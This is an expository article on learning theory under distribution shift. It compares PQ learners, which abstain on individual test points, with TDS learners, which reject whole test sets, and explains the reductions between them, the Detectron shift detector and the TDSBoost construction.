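# Rejecting test points and rejecting test sets: reductions and separations between PQ learning and testable learning with distribution shift

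## What do the two kinds of learner promise?

Learning with distribution shift is a branch of computational learning theory that studies what an algorithm can guarantee when the data it has to classify differ from the data it learned from. In the basic version of the problem, the algorithm receives a sample of points labeled 0 or 1 from a *training distribution* and a sample of unlabeled points from a *test distribution*. It has to produce a rule that labels further points from the test distribution. Because it has no test labels, it cannot check its rule on the new data.

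Recent work on fast algorithms for learning under distribution shift has concentrated on two models, both of which allow the algorithm to abstain. A PQ learner decides point by point, labelling some test points and abstaining on others. A learner for testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learner, either accepts the test set and labels every point in it, or rejects the set and labels none. Deciding once for the whole set seems easier than deciding separately for each point, and much of the theory concerns whether it is.

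### Why a learner needs the option to refuse

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 to detect abnormal ones. It may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes, because its training data contained none. This is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs (here, the scans) differs between training and test but the rule that labels them as normal or abnormal stays the same. The shift is *arbitrary* if the test distribution is unrestricted. An adversary may have chosen that distribution, and it may have no points in common with the training distribution.

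No algorithm can always predict well under arbitrary covariate shift, for two reasons. First, some test points may be so far from every training point that the training labels don't determine theirs. Second, a rule learned from a finite sample usually makes mistakes in some small region, even close to the training data, and the test distribution may put all its weight there. A rule with an error rate of 0.1% on the training distribution can then be wrong on every test point, since an adversary who finds a single mistake can repeat it as often as he likes.

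Earlier research on this problem, under the name domain adaptation, required the algorithm to label every test point and restricted the shift. Some papers assumed that no point is more than M times as likely under the test distribution as under the training distribution. Others bounded the test error using a measure of distance between the two distributions, but the known algorithms for computing these distances take exponential time even for simple kinds of rule. The PQ and TDS models drop the restriction on the shift and let the learner refuse.

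### Rules, distributions and efficiency

Some assumption about the labelling rule is still necessary. The learner knows a *concept class*, which is a set of candidate rules. In the *realizable* setting, one rule f in this class labels every training and test point correctly. In the *agnostic* setting, such a rule may not exist, so the guarantees must allow for the joint error λ, the smallest sum of training and test error that a single rule in the class achieves. Everything below assumes the realizable setting unless stated otherwise.

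The standard example of a concept class is the class of *halfspaces*. A halfspace in d dimensions labels a point x by which side of a hyperplane it lies on, which is given by the sign of w · x − τ for a fixed direction w and offset τ. If τ = 0, the hyperplane passes through the origin and the halfspace is *homogeneous*. In one dimension, a halfspace is a threshold on the line.

A guarantee is *distribution-free* if it holds for every training distribution. It is *distribution-specific* if it holds only for one fixed training distribution, most often the standard Gaussian or the uniform distribution on the corners of a cube. The test distribution is arbitrary in both cases, so even a distribution-specific guarantee covers any shift from the training distribution.

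An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially in the dimension d and in the inverses of the error and failure parameters. Distribution-specific guarantees are often somewhat weaker, with running times such as d raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. This is polynomial in d for any fixed ε.

The hard part of PQ learning is finding a good rule and a good set of refusals in reasonable time, rather than getting enough data. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, up to logarithmic factors, v/ε² training points and as many test points suffice, and that some classes need that many. Here v is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a concept class is (d + 1 for halfspaces). When the training and test distributions are the same, about v/ε points are enough, so handling arbitrary shift takes roughly 1/ε times as much data, which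 is a modest increase.

### The promise of a PQ learner

Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ learning in 2020. P and Q are their letters for the training and the test distribution. A PQ learner outputs two functions, a *hypothesis* h that predicts labels and a *selector* g that decides where to use it: g(x) = 1 means predict on x, and g(x) = 0 means abstain. With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, both of the following must hold for every test distribution and every rule f in the class:

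- **Accuracy:** for x from the test distribution, Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x) and g(x) = 1] ≤ ε.
- **Rejection rate:** for x from the training distribution, Pr[g(x) = 0] ≤ η.

The original definition had a single parameter, which bounded the sum of the error and the rejection rate. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, bound the two separately. The separate bounds show that, with a fixed number of training points, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues can halve its error on the test distribution by roughly doubling its rejection rate.

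The accuracy condition limits the share of *all* test points that the learner both accepts and gets wrong, not the error rate among accepted points. If the selector accepts only 1% of the test distribution and ε is 0.01, every accepted prediction may be wrong. The condition also applies only to the test distribution. A user who wants accuracy on training-like data as well can give the learner a test sample that mixes equal parts of both distributions, with a suitably smaller ε. Goldwasser and colleagues do this, and extend the method to several test distributions at once.

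Rejections are counted on the training distribution, even though the user cares about the test points, because no learner can promise few rejections on the test distribution. That distribution may consist entirely of points about which the training data give no information. With no limit on rejections at all, a learner could abstain everywhere and never err. A limit on the training distribution prevents this and is still achievable.

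It also yields a limit on the test distribution whenever the two distributions are close. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Abstention is an event like any other, so

rejection rate on the test distribution ≤ η + total variation distance.

The learner abstains on at most a fraction η of the test points if the two distributions are equal, but if they do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the bound allows it to abstain on every point. Goldwasser and colleagues add a second bound that is often sharper. It covers only the rejected points that are at most Λ times as likely under the test distribution as under the training distribution, and these make up at most Λη of the test distribution. The learner therefore has to answer nearly always in regions that the training data covered fairly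 well.

The bound applies to the training population as a whole, not to each group within it. If a group is rare in the training data, a selector can reject all its members and still keep η small. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning to classify faces by gender, because systems trained mostly on light-skinned faces would reject some groups more often than others.

### The promise of a TDS learner

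Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, introduced the second model in a paper that first appeared in 2023. They took the idea from testable learning, in which an algorithm checks whether its training data satisfy an assumption, such as being Gaussian, before it vouches for its output. A TDS learner receives the same two samples as a PQ learner. It then either outputs "reject", or outputs "accept" together with a hypothesis h, subject to two conditions:

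- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, then Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x from the test distribution.
- **Completeness:** if the training and test distributions over inputs are equal, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Unlike PQ learning, TDS learning has no rejection rate η in its definition. Instead, completeness prevents the learner from always rejecting, but it applies only when the training and test distributions are equal. If they differ at all, a TDS learner may reject the test set. Goel and colleagues point out that the first TDS algorithms could do this even when the total variation distance between the distributions was far smaller than ε.

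The definition also does not require a TDS learner to detect every shift, only those that would make its hypothesis inaccurate. The learner may accept a test set that looks nothing like the training set if its hypothesis is accurate there. This freedom matters because deciding whether two distributions are equal can take a number of samples exponential in the dimension, even in simple cases.

Reducing the failure probability δ is harder without test labels. In ordinary learning, an algorithm that succeeds two times out of three becomes reliable if one runs it repeatedly and keeps the hypothesis that does best on fresh labelled data. A TDS learner has no labelled test data, so Klivans and colleagues needed a separate argument to show how it can reduce δ.

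### A threshold on a line

Let the training points be uniform on [−1, 1], and let the unknown rule give label 1 to every x ≥ θ and label 0 to the rest. The learner knows the form of the rule but not θ. Its training sample has a largest point with label 0 and a smallest point with label 1, and θ lies in the gap between them. Outside the gap, the learner knows every label for certain. (If all training labels are 0, the gap stretches from the largest training point to infinity.)

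With enough training points, the gap probably contains little of the training distribution. More than η/2 of the training probability can lie in the gap to the right of θ only if all n training points miss a stretch of probability η/2 there, which happens with probability at most (1 − η/2)ⁿ. The same bound holds on the left. So once n is at least (2/η) ln(2/δ), the gap has training probability at most η, except with probability δ. For η = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 740 points. A PQ learner can put its threshold anywhere in the gap and abstain on every point in the gap. It then makes no errors on any test distribution and, with probability at least 95%, rejects at most 1% of the training distribution.

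Now let the test points be uniform on [0, 1], and let θ = 0.3. A gap with training probability 0.01 has length 0.02, so the PQ learner abstains on at most 2% of the test points. The general bound based on total variation distance, which is ½ here, gives a weak limit of 51%. But every point of [0, 1] is exactly twice as likely under the test distribution as under the training distribution, so Λ = 2 and the sharper limit is 2η, or 2%. This limit applies to every valid PQ learner. If ε is at least 0.02, the learner may also accept the gap and abstain nowhere.

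Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, use the same pair of distributions, with θ = 0, to argue that a PQ learner must tolerate a great deal of shift and abstain only where its predictions might fail. Half of the training points have label 1, but nearly all the accepted test points must have label 1, so no permissible selector can trim the test points until they resemble the training sample.

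A TDS learner does not have to accept on [0, 1], because the distributions differ and so completeness does not apply. It might count the test points in the gap, find very few, and accept. Or it might compare means, find 0 for the training points and ½ for the test points, and reject. Either behaviour satisfies the definition. Klivans and colleagues use both methods, calling the first disagreement regions and the second moment matching.

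Now suppose the test points lie in [2, 3] instead. This interval has training probability zero, so a PQ learner may reject all of it without raising its rejection rate on the training distribution, and a TDS learner may reject the test set. Whether they must reject depends on the training labels. If θ = 0.3, the training sample contains points with label 1, and everything to their right also has label 1. Both learners may then accept the whole test set and label it perfectly, even though it lies outside the support of the training distribution.

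Suppose instead that every training label is 0. Then θ might be 1.5, which makes every test label 1, or 4, which makes every test label 0. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so any prediction it makes on an accepted point is wrong in one of them. The two error probabilities therefore add up to the fraction of test points it accepts. A PQ learner must keep both errors below ε, so it can accept at most a fraction 2ε of the test points, except with probability 2δ. For a TDS learner that accepts, the two errors add up to 1, so if ε is below ½ it must reject, except with probability 2δ.

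If half of the test points had stayed in [0, 1], the PQ learner could still have labelled that half, but a TDS learner with ε below ¼ would have had to reject the whole test set.

The PQ learner for thresholds never needed to look at the test points, which is unusual. Goldwasser and colleagues use a slightly richer class to show why a PQ learner usually must. Suppose the rule gives label 1 inside an unknown interval and 0 outside, and all training labels are 0. The interval may lie in the gap between any two neighbouring training points. Abstaining on every gap would mean abstaining almost everywhere, which the limit on rejections forbids. Instead, the learner rejects each gap that holds more than k test points and predicts 0 elsewhere. The interval fits within one gap, so the learner makes at most k errors on the test sample. A TDS learner can make the same count and reject the whole test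 set if any gap holds more than k test points. Kalai and Kanade (2021) note in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that PQ learning provably requires both the unlabelled test points and the option to abstain.

### Reductions, separations and the natural guess

Both tasks are easy on the line. Theorists use reductions to compare them for harder classes. A *reduction* from PQ learning to TDS learning is a procedure that solves the PQ problem by calling any TDS learner for the same class, with only polynomial extra work. The procedure may call the TDS learner many times, and its ε may be worse by a constant factor. Such a reduction turns every efficient TDS learner into an efficient PQ learner, so any proof that PQ learning is hard also shows that TDS learning is hard. If reductions exist in both directions, the two tasks are equivalent up to polynomial factors.

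A reduction may need to run the TDS learner on a modified training distribution, such as the data restricted to some region. A distribution-free guarantee still applies to that distribution, but a guarantee that covers only the Gaussian does not. An equivalence between PQ and TDS learning in the distribution-free setting therefore need not carry over to the distribution-specific setting.

A *separation* is the opposite kind of result, a proof that for some concept class, perhaps with a fixed training distribution, one task has an efficient algorithm and the other has none. Many separations in learning theory are conditional on some well-studied problem being hard. A difference between the best *known* running times is not a separation, since someone may find a better algorithm.

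There were good reasons to expect TDS learning to be strictly easier than PQ learning. Klivans and colleagues proved at the outset that any PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner, so TDS learning is never harder, but no reduction in the other direction was known. A TDS learner gives only one verdict on the test distribution, while a PQ learner must output a selector that also works on points it has never seen.

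Early algorithms were consistent with PQ learning being harder than TDS learning. According to Goel and colleagues, every PQ algorithm known in 2024 for halfspaces with Gaussian training data took time exponential in some power of d, four years after PQ learning was introduced. The first paper on TDS learning had already given a TDS algorithm for the realizable case that ran in time d raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε). Goel and colleagues then matched this running time for PQ learning, which shows that a gap between known algorithms is weak evidence that one problem is harder. But they and others extended TDS techniques to get their PQ results, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that some TDS results for special classes still have no PQ counterpart.

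In the distribution-free setting, the case rested on Kalai and Kanade's evidence that PQ learning is harder than ordinary learning without shift, even for very simple classes. Nobody had comparable evidence about TDS learning, so an efficient distribution-free TDS learner for halfspaces remained conceivable. Such a learner seemed less likely after Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the missing reduction for arbitrary training distributions in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, a result they call surprising.

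## Does a learner that rejects points give one that rejects test sets?

Any PQ learner yields a TDS learner for the same concept class, using a single run and some extra unlabelled test points. Klivans and colleagues proved this in an appendix to the paper that introduced TDS learning. The proof is short. A PQ learner can fail on a test point by predicting wrongly or by abstaining. The PQ guarantee limits wrong predictions, which we can't count without test labels. It doesn't limit abstentions under the test distribution, but we can count those by running the selector on unlabelled test points.

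### The procedure and its proof

Let ε be the test error that the TDS learner may have. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the unlabelled test sample into two parts.
2. Run the PQ learner on the training sample and the first part, with its error and rejection rate both set to ε/4. It returns a hypothesis h and a selector g.
3. Compute the fraction of points in the second part on which g abstains.
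4. If this fraction exceeds ε/3, reject the test set. Otherwise accept and output h.

The fraction in step 3 estimates the probability that g abstains on a test point. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from m independent points is too high by more than t with probability at most exp(−2mt²), and the same bound holds for its being too low by more than t.

For soundness, note that an accepting TDS learner outputs h alone, so h has to label even the points on which g would have abstained. Every mistake of h falls either on a point that g accepts or on a point that g rejects, so for x from the test distribution

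Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x) and g(x) = 1] + Pr[g(x) = 0].

The accuracy condition of PQ learning limits the first term to ε/4. If the procedure accepts, its estimate of the second term is at most ε/3. As long as that estimate is too low by no more than ε/3, the true value is at most 2ε/3 and the sum is at most 11ε/12, which is below ε. This calculation counts every abstention as a mistake. The classifier may label some of those points correctly, but the procedure can't check this without test labels.

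To prove completeness, suppose the training and test distributions are equal. Then g abstains on test points as often as on training points, so at most ε/4 of the time. The procedure can reject only if the estimated abstention rate exceeds the true rate by more than ε/12. With (72/ε²) ln(2/δ) points in the second part, this happens with probability at most δ/2. If the PQ learner also fails with probability at most δ/2, the procedure fails with probability at most δ.

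Only the completeness part of the proof uses the limit on rejections. Soundness would hold even for a selector that always abstained, because step 4 would then reject every test set.

The second part of the test sample must be fresh, because the PQ learner chose the selector g after seeing the first part. Suppose the test distribution is continuous and we change g to accept every point in the first part. These points have probability zero under the test distribution, and accepting more points cannot raise the rejection rate on the training distribution. The altered algorithm therefore still meets both PQ conditions, but it never abstains on the first part. A procedure that counted abstentions on the first part would then accept every test set, however bad h was.

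The fractions ¼ and ⅓ are chosen for convenience. If the PQ learner has error γ and rejection rate η, and the estimate is accurate to within t, then any threshold between η + t and ε − γ − t works. Such a threshold exists whenever ε is at least γ + η + 2t. Running the PQ learner with a quarter of the target error increases a running time of d^(c·log(1/ε)) only by a factor of d^(c·log 4), which is polynomial in d.

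### An example with numbers

Let the target error be 0.04. Take a PQ learner with error and rejection rate 0.01, a threshold of 0.02, and an estimate that is accurate to within 0.005.

If the procedure accepts, g abstains on at most 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.025 of the test distribution. Mistakes where it does not abstain add at most 0.01, so the test error is at most 0.035. If the two distributions are equal, g abstains on at most 0.01 of the test distribution, the estimate is at most 0.015, and the procedure accepts. When the true abstention probability is between 0.015 and 0.025, the procedure may accept or reject, and either is permissible.

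The procedure only has to accept when the abstention probability is at most 0.01 and reject when it is above 0.03. The Chernoff bound, which is sharper for rare events, shows that about 1,900 fresh test points are enough to keep the probability of failure in each case to at most 2.5%. With Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 74,000 points to guarantee that the estimate is too high by more than 0.005 with probability at most 2.5%, and likewise for too low. In general, the number of extra points need only grow like 1/ε, not 1/ε².

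In the threshold example from the previous section, every training label is 0 and the test points are split evenly between [0, 1] and [2, 3]. The PQ learner abstains on about half of the test points, so the procedure rejects the whole set and discards good predictions for the other half.

### Fixed training distributions, lower bounds and tolerance

The procedure gives the PQ learner samples from the original training and test distributions, without reweighting or filtering them. Klivans and colleagues point out that the reduction therefore also holds for a fixed training distribution. For example, a PQ learner gives a TDS learner for Gaussian training data even if it works only for Gaussian training data.

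Kalai and Kanade showed that distribution-free PQ learning is equivalent to distribution-free reliable learning, which is learning from noisy labels while almost entirely avoiding one kind of mistake, such as false positives. Together with the procedure above, their result turns any distribution-free reliable learner into a distribution-free TDS learner. This applies to parities, which Klivans and colleagues cite in their 2026 equivalence paper as a class with efficient reliable learners. But Kalai and Kanade's reduction changes the distribution over inputs, so this route does not turn a reliable learner that works only for Gaussian data into a TDS learner for Gaussian data.

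The reduction also transfers lower bounds from TDS learners to PQ learners. Consider monotone rules on the corners of a d-dimensional cube, where switching a coordinate from −1 to 1 never changes the label from 1 to 0. For uniform training data and large d, Klivans and colleagues proved that a TDS learner with error and failure probability at most 0.1 needs more than 2^(0.04d) points from at least one of the two distributions. The reduction adds only a constant number of points at this error level, so a PQ learner with error and rejection rate 0.025 and failure probability 0.05 also needs exponentially many points.

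The converted learner also accepts some shifted test sets. In the numerical example, the bound from the previous section limits g's abstention rate on the test distribution to 0.01 plus the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. The learner therefore accepts, up to its failure probability, whenever that distance is at most 0.005. It also accepts if no point is more than 1.5 times as likely under the test distribution as under the training distribution, because g then abstains on at most 0.015 of the test points. The total variation distance can be as large as ⅓ in that case. Goel and colleagues call a TDS learner *tolerant* if it must accept whenever the distance is at most some chosen θ. They convert any PQ learner into a tolerant TDS learner by raising the threshold by θ, which also adds θ to the error guarantee. They get their tolerant learner for halfspaces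 with Gaussian training data and noise-free labels this way, but with noisy labels the conversion is less accurate than a direct TDS algorithm can be.

### The Detectron

Before TDS learning was defined, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) introduced the Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. This practical test uses ideas from PQ learning to judge a whole test set. It takes a classifier already in use and a few unlabelled test points, and raises an alarm if the classifier may no longer be reliable.

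The Detectron adapts Rejectron, the PQ algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues. Rejectron fits a hypothesis h to the training points. It then searches the concept class for a rule that agrees with h on the training points but differs from it on many test points, abstains wherever the two differ, and repeats the search on the remaining test points. It stops when no such rule differs from h on more than a small fraction of the test points. The true rule f also agrees with h on the training points, so it is one of the candidates, and when the search stops, h and f can differ on only a few of the remaining test points.

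Such an exhaustive search is impractical for neural networks. Rejectron also handles only two labels, and with n training and n test points, each search uses a data set of n² + n points. The Detectron replaces the search with ordinary training of a copy of the classifier, which learns to label the training points correctly while contradicting the original on the test points. With N test points, each contradiction has weight 1/(N + 1), so contradicting the original on all N counts for less than labeling one more training point correctly. Training stops early if performance on held-out training data drops by more than 5%. The procedure trains up to five copies in turn, each to contradict the original on the test points where no earlier copy did, and records the share of test points on which at least one copy contradicts the original.

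Some contradiction is possible even without a shift. To measure how much is normal, Ginsberg and colleagues run the same procedure on 100 random sets of N unseen points from the training distribution. The Detectron raises an alarm if the share of contradicted points in the test set exceeds the 95th percentile of these runs, so false alarms occur about 5% of the time when the distributions are equal. A second version compares the entropy of the combined predictions, which measures their uncertainty, instead of counting contradictions.

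Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions on three shifts that had reduced their classifiers' accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected version of a standard set of photographs, Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and the UCI heart disease data come from patients in several countries. The table gives the share of 100 random test sets on which each method raised an alarm, with the false alarm rate held at 5%. The comparison row shows the best result among seven other methods for each number of test points.

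| Test data | Method | 10 points | 20 points | 50 points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron, contradictions | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| | Detectron, entropy | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| | Best other method | 33% | 52% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | Detectron, contradictions | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| | Detectron, entropy | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Best other method | 42% | 62% | 89% |
| UCI heart disease | Detectron, contradictions | 24% | 57% | 82% |
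| | Detectron, entropy | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| | Best other method | 15% | 51% | 98% |

The advantage is largest on Camelyon17 with sets of ten points. On CIFAR-10.1, both versions still miss nearly two thirds of the shifted ten-point sets.

The calibration runs give the Detectron a counterpart to completeness but not to soundness. If it raises no alarm, there is no guaranteed bound on the classifier's error on the test distribution. Training may fail to find a contradicting classifier even though one exists, so the argument that makes Rejectron safe does not apply. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that the Detectron may miss harmful shifts for some choices of model class.

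Their theorem concerns the opposite case, showing that the two distributions must differ if a second classifier is sufficiently likely to contradict the first more often on unseen test points than on unseen training points. The practical test doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions, since it trains the second classifier on the same test points on which it counts disagreements. Ginsberg and colleagues reuse the points because splitting a sample of ten would leave too few for a reliable estimate. The calibration runs reuse their points in the same way, which controls the false-alarm rate but does not provide the missing bound on test error.

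The Detectron can also raise an alarm when a shift is harmless. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) gives an example in which another classifier disagrees with the original on the new data, even though the original is still accurate there. A TDS learner may reject such a test set too. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) develop a successor to the Detectron that does not need the training data once the classifier is in use. They prove that it detects harmful shifts and seldom raises an alarm for harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift. By contrast, a TDS learner's soundness holds for every test distribution, provided that the true rule belongs to the known concept class.

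## Does a learner that rejects test sets give one that rejects points?

It does if the learner works for any training distribution. Klivans and colleagues proved at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory that any such distribution-free TDS learner can be turned into a distribution-free PQ learner for the same concept class. PQ learners also yield TDS learners, so the two tasks are equivalent in the distribution-free setting, and evidence that one is hard is also evidence that the other is.

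Splitting the test set at random into small parts, running the TDS learner on each, and abstaining on the parts it rejects does not give a PQ learner, because every part is a sample from the same test distribution. If the learner can predict the labels for only half of the test points, because the rest lie in a different region, then the same is true of about half of the points in each part, and the learner has to reject every part.

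At the other extreme, the selector could give the learner a test set of a thousand copies of a single point x, and abstain on x if the learner rejects. A TDS learner only has to accept when the training and test distributions are equal, and a distribution concentrated on one point never equals a spread-out one. The learner may therefore reject every such set, even when x is a typical training point, and the selector would then abstain everywhere.

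A working reduction has to divide the input space into regions, so that the learner can accept some and the selector can abstain on others. Klivans and colleagues find these regions from the TDS learner's rejections. If the learner rejects, it has detected some difference between training and test points, and the reduction uses this to sort individual points.

The theorem assumes a TDS learner that uses m samples and has error ε and failure probability 0.01. The algorithm TDSBoost runs this learner many times and outputs a hypothesis h and a selector g. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error and the rejection rate are both at most a constant times ε. The number of runs, the extra samples and the extra time are polynomial in m, 1/ε and log(1/δ). A modified version handles noisy labels with a weaker guarantee.

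### From rejecting a set to testing a point

The example is again a threshold on the line. The training points are uniform on [−1, 1] and the threshold is at 1.5, so every training label is 0. Half of the test points are uniform on [0, 1] and half on [2, 3]. The TDS learner takes 1,000 test points and rejects if more than 20 of them lie in the gap where labels are uncertain, which here is everything to the right of the largest training point. If the learner accepts, it predicts 0 in the gap. With a training sample of similar size, this is a valid TDS learner for thresholds with ε = 0.04, for any training distribution.

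The learner rejects this test set because about 500 points lie in the gap. It would almost certainly accept a set of 1,000 fresh training points. If we replace those training points with the test points one at a time, the verdict starts at "accept" and ends at "reject", so at least one replacement must change the verdict.

In the example, this happens after about 40 replacements. The set then has 40 test points, 959 training points and one free place. With a probability of about one in eight, exactly 20 of the 999 points lie in the gap. In that case, the learner rejects if the point x in the free place lies in [2, 3] and accepts if x lies in [−1, 1] (apart from a thin strip between the largest training point and 1). Fixing the other 999 points therefore turns the test for sets into a test for single points, which accepts all training points and only half of the test points.

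This is a *hybrid argument*, named after the mixed sets in the middle. Kothari and Livni earlier used a similar argument to turn an algorithm that recognises random labels into a learning algorithm. Klivans and colleagues carry out the hybrid argument for a general TDS learner in two steps.

The first step fixes the labelled training sample. Suppose the learner rejects sets from the test distribution with probability at least 0.02. By completeness, it rejects sets of fresh training points with probability at most 0.01, so its acceptance probabilities on test sets and fresh training sets differ by at least 0.01. This difference is an average over training samples, and a particular sample may have none. But because no difference can exceed 1, an average of 0.01 requires at least 0.5% of samples to have a difference of 0.005 or more. The algorithm draws samples until it finds one whose estimated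 difference is large enough. After about 920 draws, the chance that no sample has had a true difference of at least 0.005 is below 1%. Allowing for errors in the estimates, the chosen sample's true difference is at least 0.003.

The second step looks for the right place and the right companions. Let pᵢ be the probability that the learner accepts a set whose first i points come from the test distribution and whose other m − i points come from the training distribution. Then

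p₀ − pₘ = (p₀ − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂) + … + (pₘ₋₁ − pₘ) ≥ 0.003.

The sum has m terms, so at least one of them is 0.003/m or more. That term is an average over the choice of the other m − 1 points, so, as before, at least a 1/(1000m) fraction of the choices give a difference of at least 1/(1000m). The algorithm tries each place with many random choices of the other points, and checks each candidate on fresh points from both distributions. Each check needs on the order of m² points, because sampling noise would hide a difference of order 1/m in a smaller sample.

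The mixed sets are not samples from any single distribution, so the TDS guarantee doesn't cover the learner's decisions on them. But the proof uses only the decisions on sets made up entirely of training points or entirely of test points, and the sum implies a difference somewhere in between.

The result is a *weak distinguisher*, a test on one point that distinguishes training points from test points slightly better than chance. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether x comes from the training or the test distribution. If the probability of acceptance is 2γ higher for training points than for test points, the distinguisher correctly identifies the source of x with probability ½ + γ, where γ is its *advantage*. The proof guarantees an advantage of order 1/m, though in the threshold example it is much larger, at ¼.

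### Why ordinary boosting gets stuck

An advantage of order 1/m is far too small for a selector. *Boosting* is the standard way to turn many weak rules into a strong one. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, repeatedly gives more weight to the points that earlier rules got wrong and looks for a rule that beats chance on the reweighted points. It then takes a weighted vote of all the rules.

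This would work if the TDS learner rejected every pair of distributions that AdaBoost produced. Each rejection would give another weak distinguisher, and the vote would separate nearly all training points from nearly all test points. The selector could then accept only the points that the vote classifies as training points. Hardly any test points would pass, so the hypothesis could label those few arbitrarily.

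But the learner may accept after some rounds, and it must accept if the reweighted distributions are equal. When it accepts, it outputs a hypothesis but no distinguisher, so AdaBoost cannot continue. The hypothesis doesn't solve the original problem either, because the learner guarantees low error only on the reweighted test distribution. For example, if a region holds half of the original test points but only 1% of the weight after reweighting, a hypothesis with 1% error on the reweighted distribution could be wrong on the entire region.

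So the reduction needs a form of boosting in which an accepted hypothesis remains useful. If the learner works on one region at a time, it can permanently label the points in a region with the hypothesis it finds there, while the search for distinguishers continues in the other regions.

### Boosting as a random walk

Long and Servedio's *Martingale Boosting* (2005) had described a method with this structure for a different purpose, boosting when labels are randomly flipped. The method sorts points through a triangular grid of nodes, with one node at the top level, two at the next, and so on. Each node has its own weak rule, which sends a point left or right to a node on the level below. A point's place in a level depends only on how many times it has gone right, so different routes with the same count meet at the same node. With T levels the grid has T(T + 1)/2 nodes, whereas a tree in which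 routes never met would have more than 2ᵀ⁻¹.

The reduction's rules should send training points mostly to the right and test points mostly to the left. A weak distinguisher doesn't do this by itself. In the example, it accepts every training point and half of the test points. If accepted points went right, the training points would always go right, but the test points would go left half the time and show no drift. A weaker distinguisher that accepted 98% of test points would send nearly everything to the right.

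Long and Servedio correct this by reversing some of the more common verdicts. Let r be the share of points that get the more common verdict in an equal mix of training and test points. The corrected rule keeps that verdict with probability 1/(2r) and otherwise reverses it, and it never reverses the less common verdict. In the example, the distinguisher accepts ¾ of the mix, so the rule keeps an acceptance with probability ⅔. Training points now go right with probability ⅔, and test points go left with probability ½ + ½ · ⅓ = ⅔. In general, Long and Servedio (2008) prove in the full version of *Martingale Boosting* that each kind of point moves towards its own side with probability at least ½ + γ/2 after balancing, so balancing removes at most half of the advantage.

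Each point thus performs a biased random walk. After T steps, a training point has gone right at least T/2 + γT/2 times on average. To end up in the left half, it must fall short of this average by γT/2. The steps are not independent, because the rule at each node differs and the route determines which rules a point meets. But the bias is at least γ/2 at every node, whatever the point's earlier route. That is enough for Azuma's inequality, a bound for sums whose steps may depend on earlier ones (the theory of such sums, called martingales, gives the method its name). It shows that the probability of ending up on the wrong side is at most exp(−γ²T/8). With

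T = 8 ln(2/ε)/γ²

levels, this probability is at most ε/2. Since γ is of order 1/m, the number of levels is of order m² log(1/ε).

### TDSBoost

TDSBoost builds the grid from the top down. At each node above the last level, it does the following:

1. Estimate the probability that a training point reaches the node, and the same for a test point. If either is below a cutoff of about ε/T², stop here. Abstain at this node if training points are rare, and predict label 1 if test points are rare.
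2. Otherwise, run the TDS learner repeatedly on training and test points that reach the node. If it accepts in at least 95% of the runs, stop here and predict with a majority vote of the hypotheses from the accepting runs.
3. Otherwise, use the hybrid argument to find a weak distinguisher for the points that reach this node. Balance it and use it to send points left or right to the next level.

A *leaf* is a node where the algorithm stops or any node on the last level. If the learner does not usually accept there, the selector uses only the walk, accepting points in the right half and abstaining on those in the left half.

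To get samples for step 2, the algorithm draws points from the original distributions, sends them through the part of the grid already built, and keeps those that reach the node. The training points keep their labels, and the same rule f is correct for all of them. The TDS learner's problem at every node is therefore an ordinary realizable one, but with different training and test distributions.

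Step 1 stops at nodes that few points reach, because this sampling would be slow there. Long and Servedio also stop at such nodes. Stopping has little effect in PQ learning, since abstaining where training points are rare hardly changes the rejection rate, and guessing where test points are rare hardly changes the error.

Steps 2 and 3 cover every case. The algorithm estimates the acceptance probability to within 0.01. If the estimate is below 0.95, the learner rejects with probability more than 0.04, which is enough for the hybrid argument. If the estimate is 0.95 or higher, the learner accepts often enough for a majority vote. An acceptance halted AdaBoost, but here it only ends the work at one node.

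In the threshold example, suppose the algorithm finds the same distinguisher at each node. The top node sends right ⅔ of the training points, ⅔ of the test points from [0, 1], and none of the points from [2, 3]. The test points on the right therefore all lie in [0, 1], and the TDS learner accepts and correctly predicts 0.

The left node receives all the points from [2, 3] and ⅓ of the rest, so the learner rejects again. Points from [2, 3] now make up ¾ of the test points there. The new balanced rule sends points from [−1, 1] right with probability ⅘ and still sends all those from [2, 3] left. The share of training points that remain falls to 1/15 after two steps to the left, 1/255 after three, and 1/65,535 after four. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.04, the cutoff in step 1 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, ignoring constants. The share falls below this after six steps to the left, and the algorithm abstains at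 that node.

The final selector therefore abstains on every point in [2, 3] and almost never on points in [−1, 1]. The TDS learner can only reject a test set as a whole, but running it repeatedly identifies the half that it could not label.

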